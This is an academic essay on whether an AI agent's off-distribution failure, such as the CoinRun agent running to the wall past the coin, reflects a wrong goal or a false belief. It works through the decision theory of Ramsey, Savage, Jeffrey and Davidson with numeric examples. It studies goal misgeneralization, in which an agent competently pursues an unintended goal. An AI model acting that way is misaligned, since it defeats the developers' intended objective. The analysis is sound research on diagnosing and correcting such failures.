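# Telling a wrong goal from a false belief in the failures of AI agents

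## A failure that a wrong goal and a false belief both explain

People explain what others do by pairing a belief with a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on the American philosopher Donald Davidson gives the example of someone who flips a light switch because they want light and believe that the switch turns it on. Neither the desire nor the belief explains the action alone. But someone who feels too warm and believes that the same switch works the fan will also flip it. Different pairs can produce the same action, and an onlooker who sees only the action cannot tell which pair produced it. In 1926, the Cambridge philosopher and mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how far a person's choices can nevertheless reveal both.

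The same difficulty arises in AI alignment, the field concerned with whether AI systems pursue the goals that people intend for them. A system that did well in training sometimes fails in a new situation while still acting skilfully, as if it were pursuing a different goal. A false belief about the new situation would sometimes produce exactly the same behaviour as a wrong goal, but researchers tend to conclude that the system has learned the wrong goal.

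### The fork

Suppose developers train an agent to play a simple video game. Each level runs past pits and enemies to an end wall. A coin always lies at the foot of that wall, and touching the coin earns a reward. After training, the agent reaches the coin nearly every time. The developers then try it on a new kind of level, where the path forks, with the wall to the right and the coin in plain view to the left. The agent goes right, clears every obstacle and arrives at the wall, where there is nothing to collect. This example simplifies an experiment with a game called CoinRun, reported in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022).

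The usual explanation is that the agent learned the wrong goal. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), the agent in the coin example learned "go to the end of the level" when it should have learned "collect the coin". We can call such an agent a wall-seeker. It knows that the coin is on the left but isn't trying to collect it.

But in training, every coin that gave a reward lay against the end wall. An agent that wants only the rewarding coin could have become convinced that this coin is always there, and would then take the object on the left for a decoy or scenery. This agent, a coin-seeker, has the goal the developers intended but a false belief about where the coin is.

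Numbers make the two readings comparable. A credence is the strength of a belief, on a scale from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A utility is the strength of a desire, a number for how much the agent wants an outcome. To get the expected utility of an action, one takes the utility of each outcome it might have, multiplies it by the agent's credence that things will turn out that way, and adds up the results:

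EU(*a*) = Σₛ P(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*)

Here *a* is an action, *s* ranges over the ways the world might be, P(*s*) is the agent's credence in *s*, and *u*(*a*, *s*) is the utility of what *a* brings about if *s* is true. The agent takes the action with the highest total. This simple form of the formula assumes that the action does not affect which *s* is true, which holds at the fork because turning left or right does not move the coin.

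The wall-seeker assigns a utility of 1 to reaching the wall and 0 to everything else. Its beliefs are true, so it is certain the wall is to the right. Going right therefore has an expected utility of 1 and going left has an expected utility of 0, wherever the coin is.

The coin-seeker puts utility 1 on touching the rewarding coin and 0 on everything else. It has credence 0.9 that the rewarding coin is at the wall, and credence 0.1 that it is the one on the left. So:

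EU(right) = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

EU(left) = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1

Both agents go right. A video of the test would look the same frame by frame.

Nothing hangs on the figure of 0.9. Let *p* be the agent's credence that the rewarding coin is at the wall, and suppose that it values the coin at *c* and the wall, for its own sake, at *w*. Going right is then worth *w* + *pc*, and going left is worth (1 − *p*)*c*. The agent goes right whenever

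*w* > (1 − 2*p*)*c*.

If the agent's beliefs are true, *p* is 0, and it goes right only if it values the wall more than the coin. If it cares only about the coin, *w* is 0, and it goes right whenever *p* is above one half. A failure can also come partly from a wrong goal and partly from a false belief. For example, an agent with *p* = 0.3 that values the coin at 1 will go right if it values the wall at more than 0.4. If that value is also below 1, neither the goal nor the belief would have been enough on its own to send the agent right.

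### What counts as a goal error

A policy is the rule that gives an agent's action in each situation. Behaviour alone can reveal no more than the policy, and any actual test reveals only part of it. A reward function assigns a number to each state or action. Developers write one down and use it in training to strengthen some behaviour at the expense of other behaviour. Researchers also use a reward function, or a utility function, to describe what a trained agent seems to pursue. That description is a hypothesis, whereas developers can look up the reward function they used in training.

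The fork is off-distribution, which means that it is unlike the situations the agent met in training. Off-distribution failures come in two kinds.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when an agent outside its training distribution stays competent but appears to pursue a goal other than the intended one. It can occur even when the reward function in training was correct, as in the coin game.

Capability misgeneralization is a failure outside the training distribution in which the agent no longer acts competently. For instance, it may get stuck or wander with no apparent purpose.

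*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two failures of an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the correct order by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a capability failure. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent skilfully followed the new bot around the obstacles and collected repeated penalties, although it could observe them. They count this second failure as goal misgeneralization.

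The word "appears" matters in the definition. Shah and colleagues require only that the agent's behaviour be consistent with some unintended goal while the agent still has the capabilities that the intended one calls for. They do not require that it represent the goal internally or have a "desire" to pursue it. The label therefore fits the coin-seeker at the fork about as well as the wall-seeker, because both make their way competently to the wall. It becomes misleading when someone takes it as a finding about what the agent wants. Langosco and colleagues come closer to doing so when they write that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and goals to the reward function. It is not obvious where the coin-seeker's mistake belongs in that scheme, because it is a mistake about the environment, but specifically about the part that gives reward.

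### The Ramsey–Davidson point

Davidson (2004) describes the underlying problem in an essay first published in 1980. It is relatively easy to observe which of two options a person prefers, but the preference depends on two things that nobody observes directly: how strongly the person believes that each option will have particular results, and how much the person wants those results. Davidson calls the observed preference "the resultant of two unknowns". If we knew the strengths of either the beliefs or the desires, we could infer the strengths of the other from the person's choices.

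The agent's right turn at the fork shows only that *w* is greater than (1 − 2*p*)*c*. If we also knew that the agent cared only about the coin, we could infer that *p* is above one half. If we knew instead that its beliefs were true, we could infer that it values the wall more than the coin.

An agent's choices depend on both its credences and its utilities, so a given set of choices can fit more than one pairing of the two. When it does, we can't determine which pairing is right by studying those choices further. To decide between the pairings, we need evidence from other choices, evidence of another kind, or an assumption about the agent.

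Davidson credits Ramsey with showing that choices can still separate belief from desire if there are enough of them and they fit together in the right way. Ramsey's method uses simple preferences to find a proposition that the person considers exactly as likely as its negation. Once that credence is fixed at one half, a series of wagers yields a scale of utilities, which in turn yields the person's other credences. The method requires the person's preferences to satisfy a set of constraints, which amount to a demand that the person be rational. It also requires the worth of an outcome to be the same in every state of the world, since otherwise one can rescale credences and utilities against each other without changing any choice. One turn at one fork provides far less evidence than the method needs.

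In daily life, people can usually interpret behaviour because they can take either the goal or the belief for granted. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) makes this point about animals. In most situations it is reasonable to guess that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so a dog's behaviour around unattended food is decent evidence of what the dog believes. With language models, both the goals and the beliefs are often uncertain, so the same action supports much weaker conclusions.

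The paper adds a more radical worry, that there may be no fact of the matter about which of several similar beliefs a system really has. Some differences between theories of an agent may indeed be harmless. Davidson compares the leeway in interpreting a speaker to the choice between grams and ounces, where two sets of numbers describe the same weights. But the two readings of the fork seem to differ in substance. If both agents were given convincing evidence that the coin on the left is the one that brings the reward, the coin-seeker would turn round and the wall-seeker would carry on. Hypotheses that predict different behaviour under different information make different claims about the agent, even if the test at hand cannot tell them apart.

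### More than an ambiguity in the training data

Several goals can fit the same training data. This observation is weaker and more familiar than the previous one, but easy to mistake for it. As long as the coin lies at the wall, agents that head for the coin and agents that head for the wall behave identically. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call this goal-environment ambiguity. They define a training environment as ambiguous between two utility functions if, on every training distribution, the same policies are optimal for both. Langosco and colleagues compare the situation to a problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's reward function from its observed behaviour. Two reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal in every situation the observer has seen, but different behaviour optimal elsewhere.

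If that were the only difficulty, the test that puts the coin and the wall on opposite sides would resolve it. The agent goes to the wall, so we could conclude that the wall was its goal.

That inference needs a premise, namely that the agent's beliefs at the fork are true, or at least not wrong about the coin. The definition from Friedl and colleagues shows where the premise enters. The policies that it compares are the ones that are optimal in the real environment. The paper represents the agent's own model of the environment separately, and that model plays no part in the definition. Once beliefs can vary as well, there are three agents to consider:

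| Agent | In training, with the coin at the wall | At the fork, with the coin on the left |
|---|---|---|
| Coin-seeker with true beliefs | goes to the wall | goes left |
| Wall-seeker with true beliefs | goes to the wall | goes right |
| Coin-seeker with credence 0.9 that the coin is at the wall | goes to the wall | goes right |

Training does not distinguish between the three agents. The fork should have, but it rules out only the coin-seeker with true beliefs, so the ambiguity between the other two remains.

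Perhaps a coin-seeker so badly mistaken about a coin in plain view is less likely than the wall-seeker, but that claim needs its own support. In general, it is fairly ordinary for an agent to miss its goal because of a false belief. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent navigating a grid may miss its goal and still be acting sensibly given its imperfect beliefs about the grid. The paper takes this as a reason to examine the agent's internal representations as well as its behaviour.

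### Why the diagnosis matters

Better information corrects a false belief, but a wrong goal requires different training. If the coin-seeker's credence that the coin is at the wall drops from 0.9 to 0.1, going left becomes worth 0.9 to it and going right 0.1, so it goes left. The same information doesn't change what the wall-seeker does, because it already had that information when it went right.

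In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) consider an agent that plans with two learned components, one that predicts the results of its actions and one that scores those results. Better predictions would probably reduce the agent's capability failures, but if the scoring is systematically off, they also make the agent more effective at bringing about the wrong results.

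The remedy for a wrong goal is to train on cases where pursuing it leads to different actions than pursuing the right one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) develops such a method, assuming that developers can train on these cases once they find them and that the reward in them reliably favours the true goal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of CoinRun's training levels was enough to greatly improve the agent's behaviour.

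The success of this remedy does not reveal which fault it repaired. Levels with the coin away from the wall reward the agent for going to the coin, and they also provide evidence that reaching a coin away from the wall earns a reward. They would therefore correct both an agent that seeks the wall and one that seeks the coin but has a false belief about it. For a network that turns pixels into moves, there may be hardly any way to supply information except through more training, so in practice correcting its beliefs is hard to separate from correcting its goal. The two are easier to separate in a language model, because one can tell it where the coin is and see what it does.

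This leaves several questions. What must one assume about an agent's rationality before its choices can fix both its credences and its utilities? If rationality is not enough, may one also assume that its beliefs are mostly true? What do the theorems on inferring rewards from behaviour rule out, and how do methods that estimate goals and beliefs together infer more? Do the published experiments on goal misgeneralization support a wrong goal over a false belief, or only over incompetence? How much can anyone predict about an agent off-distribution without knowing what it believes? And can a language model's answers about its aims, or researchers' ability to partly read its internal states, help distinguish a wrong goal from a false belief?

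## How choices can separate belief from desire: Ramsey, Savage and Jeffrey

Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", written in 1926, describes a traveller at a crossroads who thinks that one road is probably the right one. He takes it, but looks out for someone to ask. Ramsey suggests measuring the traveller's confidence by how far he would go out of his way to ask. Suppose that reaching the right destination is worth 10 more to him than reaching the wrong one, and that he is just willing to cross a field to ask, which lowers the value of his trip by 2. Asking gains him 10 if he is on the wrong road and nothing if he is on the right one. His credence must therefore be 0.2 that he is on the wrong road and 0.8 that he is on the right one.

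We could work that out only because we knew two utilities, the 10 and the 2. When the utilities are also unknown, Ramsey starts by finding a single credence, and all he needs to know about the person's utilities is which of two prizes she prefers.

### Ramsey's method

Ramsey calls a proposition ethically neutral for a person if two worlds that differ only in whether it is true are always worth the same to her. Suppose that Ada has no ticket in a foreign lottery and does not care how it turns out. Let *N* be the proposition that the first ball has an odd number. Ada would rather have a bicycle than a pen, and we offer her two wagers:

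- a bicycle if *N* is true and a pen if it is false
- a pen if *N* is true and a bicycle if it is false

If she has no preference between them, their expected utilities are equal:

P(*N*)·*u*(bicycle) + (1 − P(*N*))·*u*(pen) = P(*N*)·*u*(pen) + (1 − P(*N*))·*u*(bicycle)

This rearranges to

(2P(*N*) − 1) · (*u*(bicycle) − *u*(pen)) = 0.

Because Ada prefers the bicycle, the second bracket isn't zero. The first one must be, so P(*N*) = 1/2.

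We can now use wagers on *N* to compare differences in utility. If Ada is indifferent between "*A* if *N*, *D* if not" and "*B* if *N*, *C* if not", the halves cancel and *u*(*A*) − *u*(*B*) = *u*(*C*) − *u*(*D*). Suppose she is indifferent between a book for certain and a wager that brings a lamp if *N* is true and a pen if not. Then the lamp is as far above the book in utility as the book is above the pen. If she is also indifferent between the lamp for certain and a wager that brings the bicycle if *N* is true and the book if not, the bicycle is above the lamp by the same amount. We may choose the zero and the unit freely, as with a temperature scale, so let the pen be 0, the book 1, the lamp 2 and the bicycle 3.

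With a scale of utilities, we can find her credence in any other proposition *q*. We look for an outcome α that she finds exactly as good as a wager bringing β if *q* is true and γ if it is false. Using the same letters for the worths of the outcomes, as Ramsey does, α = P(*q*)·β + (1 − P(*q*))·γ, and therefore

P(*q*) = (α − γ) / (β − γ).

A different zero or unit would not change this ratio. If Ada values the book the same as a wager that gives her the bicycle if it rains tomorrow and the pen if it stays dry, her credence in rain is (1 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 1/3.

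The number is a credence only if wagers with other prizes lead to it too. With credence 1/3 in rain, the opposite wager, which gives Ada the bicycle if it stays dry and the pen if it rains, is worth 2/3 × 3 = 2, so she should find it exactly as good as the lamp. If she doesn't, no single credence and scale of fixed worths fit her choices. Ramsey's axioms require this kind of consistency. They also require enough outcomes to supply one at each point on the scale where the method needs it. Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* shows that the neutral proposition isn't essential, by proving a theorem in Ramsey's style without it.

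### A test with dice

Davidson tried the method on people in 1954, about twenty-five years before he wrote the essay about the "two unknowns". Davidson, Siegel and Suppes (1955), in *Some Experiments and Related Theory on the Measurement of Utility*, complain that earlier experimenters had measured one unknown by assuming the other. Some assumed that people's credences equalled the real odds and worked out their utilities. Others assumed that utility rose in step with money and worked out credences. Davidson and Suppes (1956), in *A Finitistic Axiomatization of Subjective Probability and Utility*, give axioms under which one can measure the two separately, and all three report experiments in their book *Decision Making* (1957).

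They first had to find an event that people consider exactly as likely to happen as not. They tried a coin, an ordinary die with odd against even, and two coins with match against mismatch, but each time most subjects preferred to bet on one outcome over the other. So they ordered special dice with one nonsense syllable, such as ZOJ, on three faces and another, such as ZEJ, on the other three. With these dice, all 19 subjects were indifferent, to within a cent, to swapping the prizes between the two syllables.

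The experimenters assigned a utility of −1 to losing 4 cents and +1 to winning 6 cents. They then looked for a loss *c* that made the subject indifferent between losing 4 cents for certain and an even bet between winning 6 cents and losing *c*. The utilities of the bet's two outcomes must average −1, so losing *c* has a utility of −3. Similar comparisons found the amounts with utilities of 3, −5 and 5. Because the six amounts are evenly spaced in utility, the subject should also be indifferent between certain other options, and the experimenters counted the subject's utility as measured only if those indifferences were confirmed too.

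They held up for 15 of the 19 subjects. One of these subjects chose between two even bets. The first was on losing 4 cents or winning *x*, and the second was on winning 6 cents or winning 11. Someone interested only in average winnings would switch to the first bet once *x* passed 21 cents. This subject's utility scale implied a switch somewhere between 14 and 18 cents, and the subject did switch in that range. The experimenters could not measure the utility of the other four subjects. Two of them didn't like gambling with their pay, and the other two were very tense and seemed aware that they were choosing erratically.

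Seven of the successful subjects then bet on one face of a four-sided die, which had a 1/4 chance of coming up. Each of three sets of prizes gave an interval for each subject's credence that the face would come up. For five of the seven, all three intervals overlapped. One subject's intervals were 0.20 to 0.24, 0.21 to 0.26 and 0.15 to 0.24, which puts the credence between 0.21 and 0.24. Four of the five had credences below 1/4.

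Davidson and colleagues say that they included the results on probability mainly to illustrate the method. They also left out most of the checks that compare a bet with a sure sum, because people may enjoy or dislike gambling for its own sake. Still, the experiment is decent evidence that the method works for some people and small stakes. Another advantage is that the prizes were cents, and a cent is presumably worth the same to someone whether the die shows ZOJ or ZEJ.

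### Savage's constant acts

The American statistician Leonard Savage, in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), derives credences and utilities without a neutral proposition. He begins with a set of states, exactly one of which is true, and a set of consequences. He defines an act as any assignment of a consequence to each state. A person ranks all the acts. If her ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, there are credences P and utilities *u* such that, of any two acts, she prefers the one with the higher value of Σₛ P(*s*)·*u*(*f*(*s*)), where *f*(*s*) is the consequence of act *f* in state *s*.

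Savage gets comparisons of credence from bets. If Ada would rather stake a bicycle on rain than on dry weather, she thinks rain is more likely. To turn such comparisons into numbers, we can compare rain with events her choices show she finds equally likely. Suppose there are ten tickets and she doesn't mind which one she bets on. If she prefers betting on rain to betting on any three tickets, but prefers betting on any four tickets to betting on rain, her credence in rain lies between 0.3 and 0.4. Savage's axioms guarantee that we can refine the comparison without limit.

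A bet reveals a person's credence only if she prefers one prize to the other. Savage defines this preference using constant acts, which bring the same consequence in every state. Ada prefers a bicycle to a pen if she prefers "a bicycle whatever happens" to "a pen whatever happens".

*Radical interpretation and decision theory* objects that many constant acts are impossible. If someone thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, the theory needs an act that has the same consequence for her whether that happens or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Gaifman and Liu (2018) reduced the requirement to two constant acts of unequal worth, but *Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that even two are too many. At the coin game's fork, the natural constant act would be to touch the rewarding coin wherever it is, and neither turn guarantees that.

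Constant acts raise a problem even when they are possible. A bicycle received in every state may not be worth the same in every state. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* points out that Savage's credences are unique only if we assume that an outcome's value doesn't vary between states.

### How the ambiguity arises

A bicycle is less useful in the rain. Suppose that Ada's credence in rain is 2/3, and that the bicycle is worth 1.5 to her if it rains and 3 if it doesn't, while the other prizes keep their worth. Getting the bicycle if it rains and a pen otherwise is then worth 2/3 × 1.5 = 1 to her, as much as the book. Ramsey's formula wrongly gives her a credence of 1/3, but the consistency check reveals the error. Getting the bicycle if it stays dry and a pen otherwise is worth 1/3 × 3 = 1 to her, so she prefers the lamp, whereas the formula implies that she would be indifferent. One of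 Savage's axioms also rules out this pattern, because it requires that someone prefer to bet on the same event whatever the prize.

Now suppose that the weather affects all prizes alike. Ada's credence in rain is 2/3, and every prize is worth half its figure on our scale if it rains and double if it stays dry. Getting the bicycle only if it rains is worth 2/3 × 1.5 = 1, and getting it only if it stays dry is worth 1/3 × 6 = 2. The book for certain is worth 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 2 = 1, and the lamp is worth twice that. These values are the same as for someone who has a credence of 1/3 in rain and values the prizes the same in any weather, so Ada passes the check.

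The trick works in general. Take an agent with credences P(*s*) and utilities *u*(*a*, *s*), and choose any other credences Q(*s*) that are above zero wherever P(*s*) is. Define new utilities

*v*(*a*, *s*) = *u*(*a*, *s*) · P(*s*)/Q(*s*).

The expected utility of any action *a* is then

Σₛ Q(*s*)·*v*(*a*, *s*) = Σₛ Q(*s*)·(P(*s*)/Q(*s*))·*u*(*a*, *s*) = Σₛ P(*s*)·*u*(*a*, *s*).

Utility is state-dependent if the worth of an outcome varies with the state in which it occurs. The standard axioms exclude some forms of this, such as a bicycle losing its worth in the rain while a lamp keeps it, but they allow the weather to change the worth of everything in proportion. We can therefore assign an agent different credences and rescale its utilities in each state to compensate, leaving the expected utility of every action, and so every choice, the same. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent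 Utility*, concludes that choices which satisfy the axioms do not identify an agent's credences, beyond showing which states the agent rules out.

At the fork, there are two possible states: the rewarding coin is at the wall, or it is on the left. The coin-seeker from before, which we will call the mistaken coin-seeker, has credence 0.9 in the first and 0.1 in the second, and values the coin at 1 in either place. If we swap its credences and rescale its utilities to compensate, a coin at the wall becomes worth 0.9/0.1 = 9 and a coin on the left 0.1/0.9 = 1/9. The result is a choosy coin-seeker, which has a fairly accurate belief about where the coin is but wants it far more at the wall than on the left.

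| | Mistaken coin-seeker | Choosy coin-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Credence that the coin is at the wall | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Credence that the coin is on the left | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Worth of a coin at the wall | 1 | 9 |
| Worth of a coin on the left | 1 | 1/9 |
| Expected utility of going right | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Expected utility of going left | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The mistaken coin-seeker has the intended goal, while the choosy coin-seeker has a distorted one.

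The choosy coin-seeker may already seem odd, and it seems odder if the level also contains gems. Suppose the mistaken coin-seeker values gems equally wherever the coin is. To match its choices everywhere, the choosy coin-seeker must value any gem 81 times as much when the coin is at the wall as when it is on the left. If we assume that a gem's worth to the agent doesn't depend on where the coin is, we can tell the two coin-seekers apart with a side bet. Given a choice between a gem if the coin is at the wall and a gem if it is on the left, the agent will bet on the place where it thinks the coin is. The assumption is reasonable, but it concerns what the agent wants, and we did not get it from the agent's choices.

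### More evidence, or known chances

If the mistaken and the choosy coin-seeker agree on how likely a piece of evidence about the coin is in each state, they will still behave alike after seeing it. In that case, we can't tell which one an agent is by giving it the evidence and watching whether it changes course.

Let ℓ(*s*) be the probability of the evidence if *s* is true. Bayes' rule multiplies each credence by ℓ(*s*) and then divides by a total to make the results add up to 1. Call the total *Z*_P for the credences P and *Z*_Q for the credences Q. After the evidence, the agent with credences Q and utilities *v* assigns to action *a* the expected utility

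Σₛ (Q(*s*)·ℓ(*s*)/*Z*_Q) · *u*(*a*, *s*)·P(*s*)/Q(*s*) = (*Z*_P/*Z*_Q) · Σₛ (P(*s*)·ℓ(*s*)/*Z*_P) · *u*(*a*, *s*).

The sum on the right is the expected utility for the agent with credences P and utilities *u*. The factor in front of it is positive and the same for every action, so both agents rank the actions in the same order.

Suppose, for instance, that the agents see something 20 times as likely if the coin is on the left. The mistaken coin-seeker's odds in favour of the wall fall from 9:1 to 9:20, so it now gives the left a credence of 20/29, or about 0.69, and turns left. The choosy coin-seeker's odds fall from 1:9 to 1:180. Going right is now worth 9 × 1/181, or about 0.05, and going left is worth 1/9 × 180/181, or about 0.11, so it turns left too. Any weaker evidence would also have turned either both agents or neither.

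Turning round therefore shows only that an agent isn't a pure wall-seeker. If the two coin-seekers interpreted the evidence differently, they could make different choices. But an observer could use that difference only by knowing how each interprets the evidence, which is also a matter of belief.

Known chances are more useful because they replace the agent's existing credences, whereas evidence only adjusts them, so a difference in starting point survives. Suppose the agent learns that a random device has placed the coin on the left with chance 0.6 and at the wall with chance 0.4, and has no other information about where the coin is. For the mistaken coin-seeker, going left is now worth 0.6 and going right 0.4, so it goes left. For the choosy coin-seeker, going left is worth 0.6 × 1/9, about 0.07, and going right 0.4 × 9 = 3.6, so it goes right.

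We can measure how much more the agent wants the coin in one place than in the other by varying the chance. If the agent is indifferent when the chance of the coin being on the left is *x*, a coin at the wall is worth *x*/(1 − *x*) times as much to it as a coin on the left. The mistaken coin-seeker is indifferent at 1/2, so its ratio is 1. The choosy coin-seeker is indifferent at 81/82, so its ratio is 81. Once we know the ratio, we can infer something about the agent's credence from its original right turn. If the ratio is 1, the agent must have thought the coin was more likely to be at the wall. If the ratio is 81, a credence of just over 1/82 that the coin was at the wall would have been enough.

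This works only if the agent adopts the stated chances as its credences and values the coin in each place as it did before. We can ask people what they would choose if the chance of rain were 60%, but their answer concerns an imaginary situation. An agent that learns only through training would have to be trained on levels whose frequencies match the stated chances, and, as usual, this training could change its goal too. A language model can read the chances but might not believe them.

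Choices can also reveal more if the agent can influence which state is true. If it could push the coin to the wall before setting out, and knew that this would work, the mistaken coin-seeker's prospects would improve only from 0.9 to 1. The choosy coin-seeker's would improve from 0.9 to 9, so it would go to much more trouble to push the coin. Some decision theorists think choices can identify beliefs only through this kind of influence. Baccelli disagrees, and argues that some theories of choice other than expected utility are less exposed to the problem.

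### The convention, and rewards that depend on the state

Most users of Savage's theorem assume by convention that each consequence has the same worth in every state. The economist Edi Karni, whom Baccelli quotes, observes that this convention doesn't follow from the axioms and doesn't affect choice. Someone who values a consequence differently in different states can make exactly the same choices as someone who doesn't. In *On the Uniqueness of Subjective Probabilities*, Karni and Schmeidler work in Savage's framework but let utility vary with events. The probabilities they derive are no longer unique, so they need a separate economic argument to select one set.

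Ramsey's neutral proposition does not avoid the problem either. If we identify it only by Ada's indifference to swapping the prizes, the rescaling applies, and she might have credence 1/3 in it and utilities that vary to match. Ramsey's own definition does exclude this, because it requires that the truth of the proposition make no difference to her. But no wager can show that she meets this requirement, because no wager lets her choose whether the proposition is true. Baccelli comments that the method fails "unless one equates solving a problem with assuming that it is solved". That is a little harsh on Ramsey, because we can often quite safely assume that a person doesn't care about a foreign lottery. This is much safer than assuming that the weather makes no difference to what a bicycle is worth.

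The statisticians Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane (1990) raised another objection to the convention, which is that it can be applied in more than one way. Suppose that Ada finds a bet of one dollar on rain exactly as good as a bet of one dollar on dry weather. If a dollar is worth the same to her in both states, her credence in rain is 1/2. Now suppose that a crown buys one dollar if it rains and two if it stays dry. One crown on dry weather is then as good as two dollars on dry weather, which is as good as two dollars on rain, or two crowns on rain (taking small sums to be worth their face value). If we instead assume that a crown is worth the same in both states, her credence in dry weather must be twice her credence in rain, so her credence in rain is 1/3. The same preferences therefore give different credences, depending on which prizes an observer assumes to have the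 same utility in every state.

In reinforcement learning, the convention looks odd because a reward function normally gives different numbers to different states. Part of the oddness comes from two meanings of "state". In reinforcement learning, a state is the whole situation, including where the agent is. Savage's states cover only what the agent is unsure of and cannot change, and anything it cares about goes into the consequences. We could therefore keep the convention by counting "touches the rewarding coin" as a consequence, worth the same wherever the coin is.

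But the choice of consequences then decides the diagnosis. If they are "touches the rewarding coin" and "doesn't touch it", the right turn shows that the agent thought the coin was more likely to be at the wall, so it had a false belief. If they are "reaches the wall" and "reaches the left end", each turn is a constant act. The right turn then shows that the agent prefers the wall, which is a wrong goal, and we learn nothing about where it thinks the coin is. Finer consequences, such as "touches a coin at the wall" and "touches a coin on the left", don't solve the problem. No act can make the agent touch a coin at the wall in the state where the coin is on the left, so we lose the constant acts that Savage's theorem needs. It isn't clear that there is a good way round this without some independent idea of what the agent cares about.

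### Jeffrey's theory and what it leaves open

The American philosopher Richard Jeffrey published a decision theory in 1965 that needs no constant acts. It has a single set of propositions, which Jeffrey treats as possible pieces of news, and a person prefers one proposition to another if she would rather learn that it is true. The utility of a proposition is the average utility of the ways in which it might be true, weighted by how likely she thinks each of them is. For two propositions *X* and *Y* that cannot both be true,

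*u*(*X* or *Y*) = (P(*X*)·*u*(*X*) + P(*Y*)·*u*(*Y*)) / (P(*X*) + P(*Y*)).

The mathematician Ethan Bolker (1966) proved that if a person's preferences between propositions satisfy certain conditions, there are credences and utilities that fit them.

In this theory, an outcome's value can depend on anything, because the proposition can include the state. The theory still distinguishes the two coin-seekers. The mistaken one would be equally pleased to learn that it will touch a coin at the wall or a coin on the left, while the choosy one would much rather learn that the coin will be at the wall. However, nobody can watch an agent choose between two pieces of news.

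Jeffrey's preferences also leave some freedom of their own. Set the utility of a tautology, a proposition that is true come what may, at 0. This makes sense because learning a tautology is no news at all. Choose a number *c* for which 1 + *c*·*u*(*X*) is above zero for every proposition *X* that she does not rule out, and define

P′(*X*) = P(*X*)·(1 + *c*·*u*(*X*))

*u*′(*X*) = *u*(*X*) / (1 + *c*·*u*(*X*)).

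The new numbers fit the same preferences. If *u*(*X*) rises, so does *u*′(*X*), so the ranking is the same as before. The tautology keeps its credence of 1 and its utility of 0. The product P′(*X*)·*u*′(*X*) equals P(*X*)·*u*(*X*), because the two brackets cancel. And for *X* and *Y* that cannot both be true,

P′(*X* or *Y*) = P(*X*) + P(*Y*) + *c*·(P(*X*)·*u*(*X*) + P(*Y*)·*u*(*Y*)) = P′(*X*) + P′(*Y*),

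so the new credences add up as credences should. Since the products and the sums both behave, Jeffrey's averaging formula holds for the new numbers as well.

Suppose Ada has credence 0.3 that she will get a promotion, which has utility 1 for her, and credence 0.4 that it will snow in Copenhagen, which is neutral for her. With *c* = 0.5, the promotion's credence rises to 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.45 and its utility drops to 1/1.5, about 0.67, while the credence for snow stays at 0.4. Ada's preferences fit both sets of numbers, so she may think snow is likelier than her promotion and want the promotion a good deal, or she may think the promotion is likelier and want it somewhat less.

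How far credences can shift depends on how high and how low utilities can go. With *c* = 0.5, nothing that Ada considers possible may have a utility of −2 or below, or its new credence would be zero or negative. If her utilities had neither an upper nor a lower limit, only *c* = 0 would be allowed and her credences would be unique. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* claims that for any two logically independent propositions whose products of credence and utility are not close to 0, two sets of credences can fit the same preferences but rank the propositions in opposite orders. That seems too strong. Each credence shifts by *c*·P(*X*)·*u*(*X*), so two propositions for which this product is equal always keep their order, and the limits on *c* may prevent other pairs from changing order. But the example of the promotion and the snow shows that preferences can leave open which of two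 things a person thinks is more likely.

Richard Bradley (1998) removes this freedom by adding conditionals to the propositions that people have preferences about. For example, someone might rather learn that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken than that there will be beer if dinner is beef. Enough preferences of this kind determine the credences uniquely. But *Radical interpretation and decision theory* argues that, although we can offer people a choice between chicken with wine and beef with beer, for many conditionals no choice would reveal which they prefer.

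James Joyce (1999) instead adds facts about which of two propositions a person is more confident in. If we know that Ada is more confident of snow than of her promotion, 0.3 × (1 + *c*) must be below 0.4, so *c* is below 1/3, which rules out the reading with *c* = 0.5. A full set of such comparisons, if it has the right structure, leaves only one set of credences. But Joyce doesn't try to derive the comparisons from her preferences, so they have to come from another source, such as asking her.

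## Attributing beliefs and desires together: Davidson, Lewis and the principle of charity

Asking Ada whether she thinks snow is more likely than her promotion helps only if we understand her answer. Ramsey's wagers also depend on a shared language, because we have to describe them to her. *Radical interpretation and decision theory* notes that Davidson rejected Ramsey's method as a starting point for this reason. He wanted to know how we could come to understand someone when we don't yet know anything about her beliefs, desires or language.

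Davidson set out the problem of radical interpretation in "Radical Interpretation" (1973) and "Belief and the Basis of Meaning" (1974). The problem is to work out what a person means and believes using only what we can observe of her behaviour and surroundings. This adds meaning as a third unknown to Ramsey's two, belief and desire.

### Holding belief steady

Suppose that a speaker of an unfamiliar language says "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. (The word comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, Davidson's teacher.) He may mean that there is a rabbit, or he may mean that a fox is near because he wrongly believes that rabbits run only from foxes. As at the fork, both explanations fit what we observe, but only one involves a false belief.

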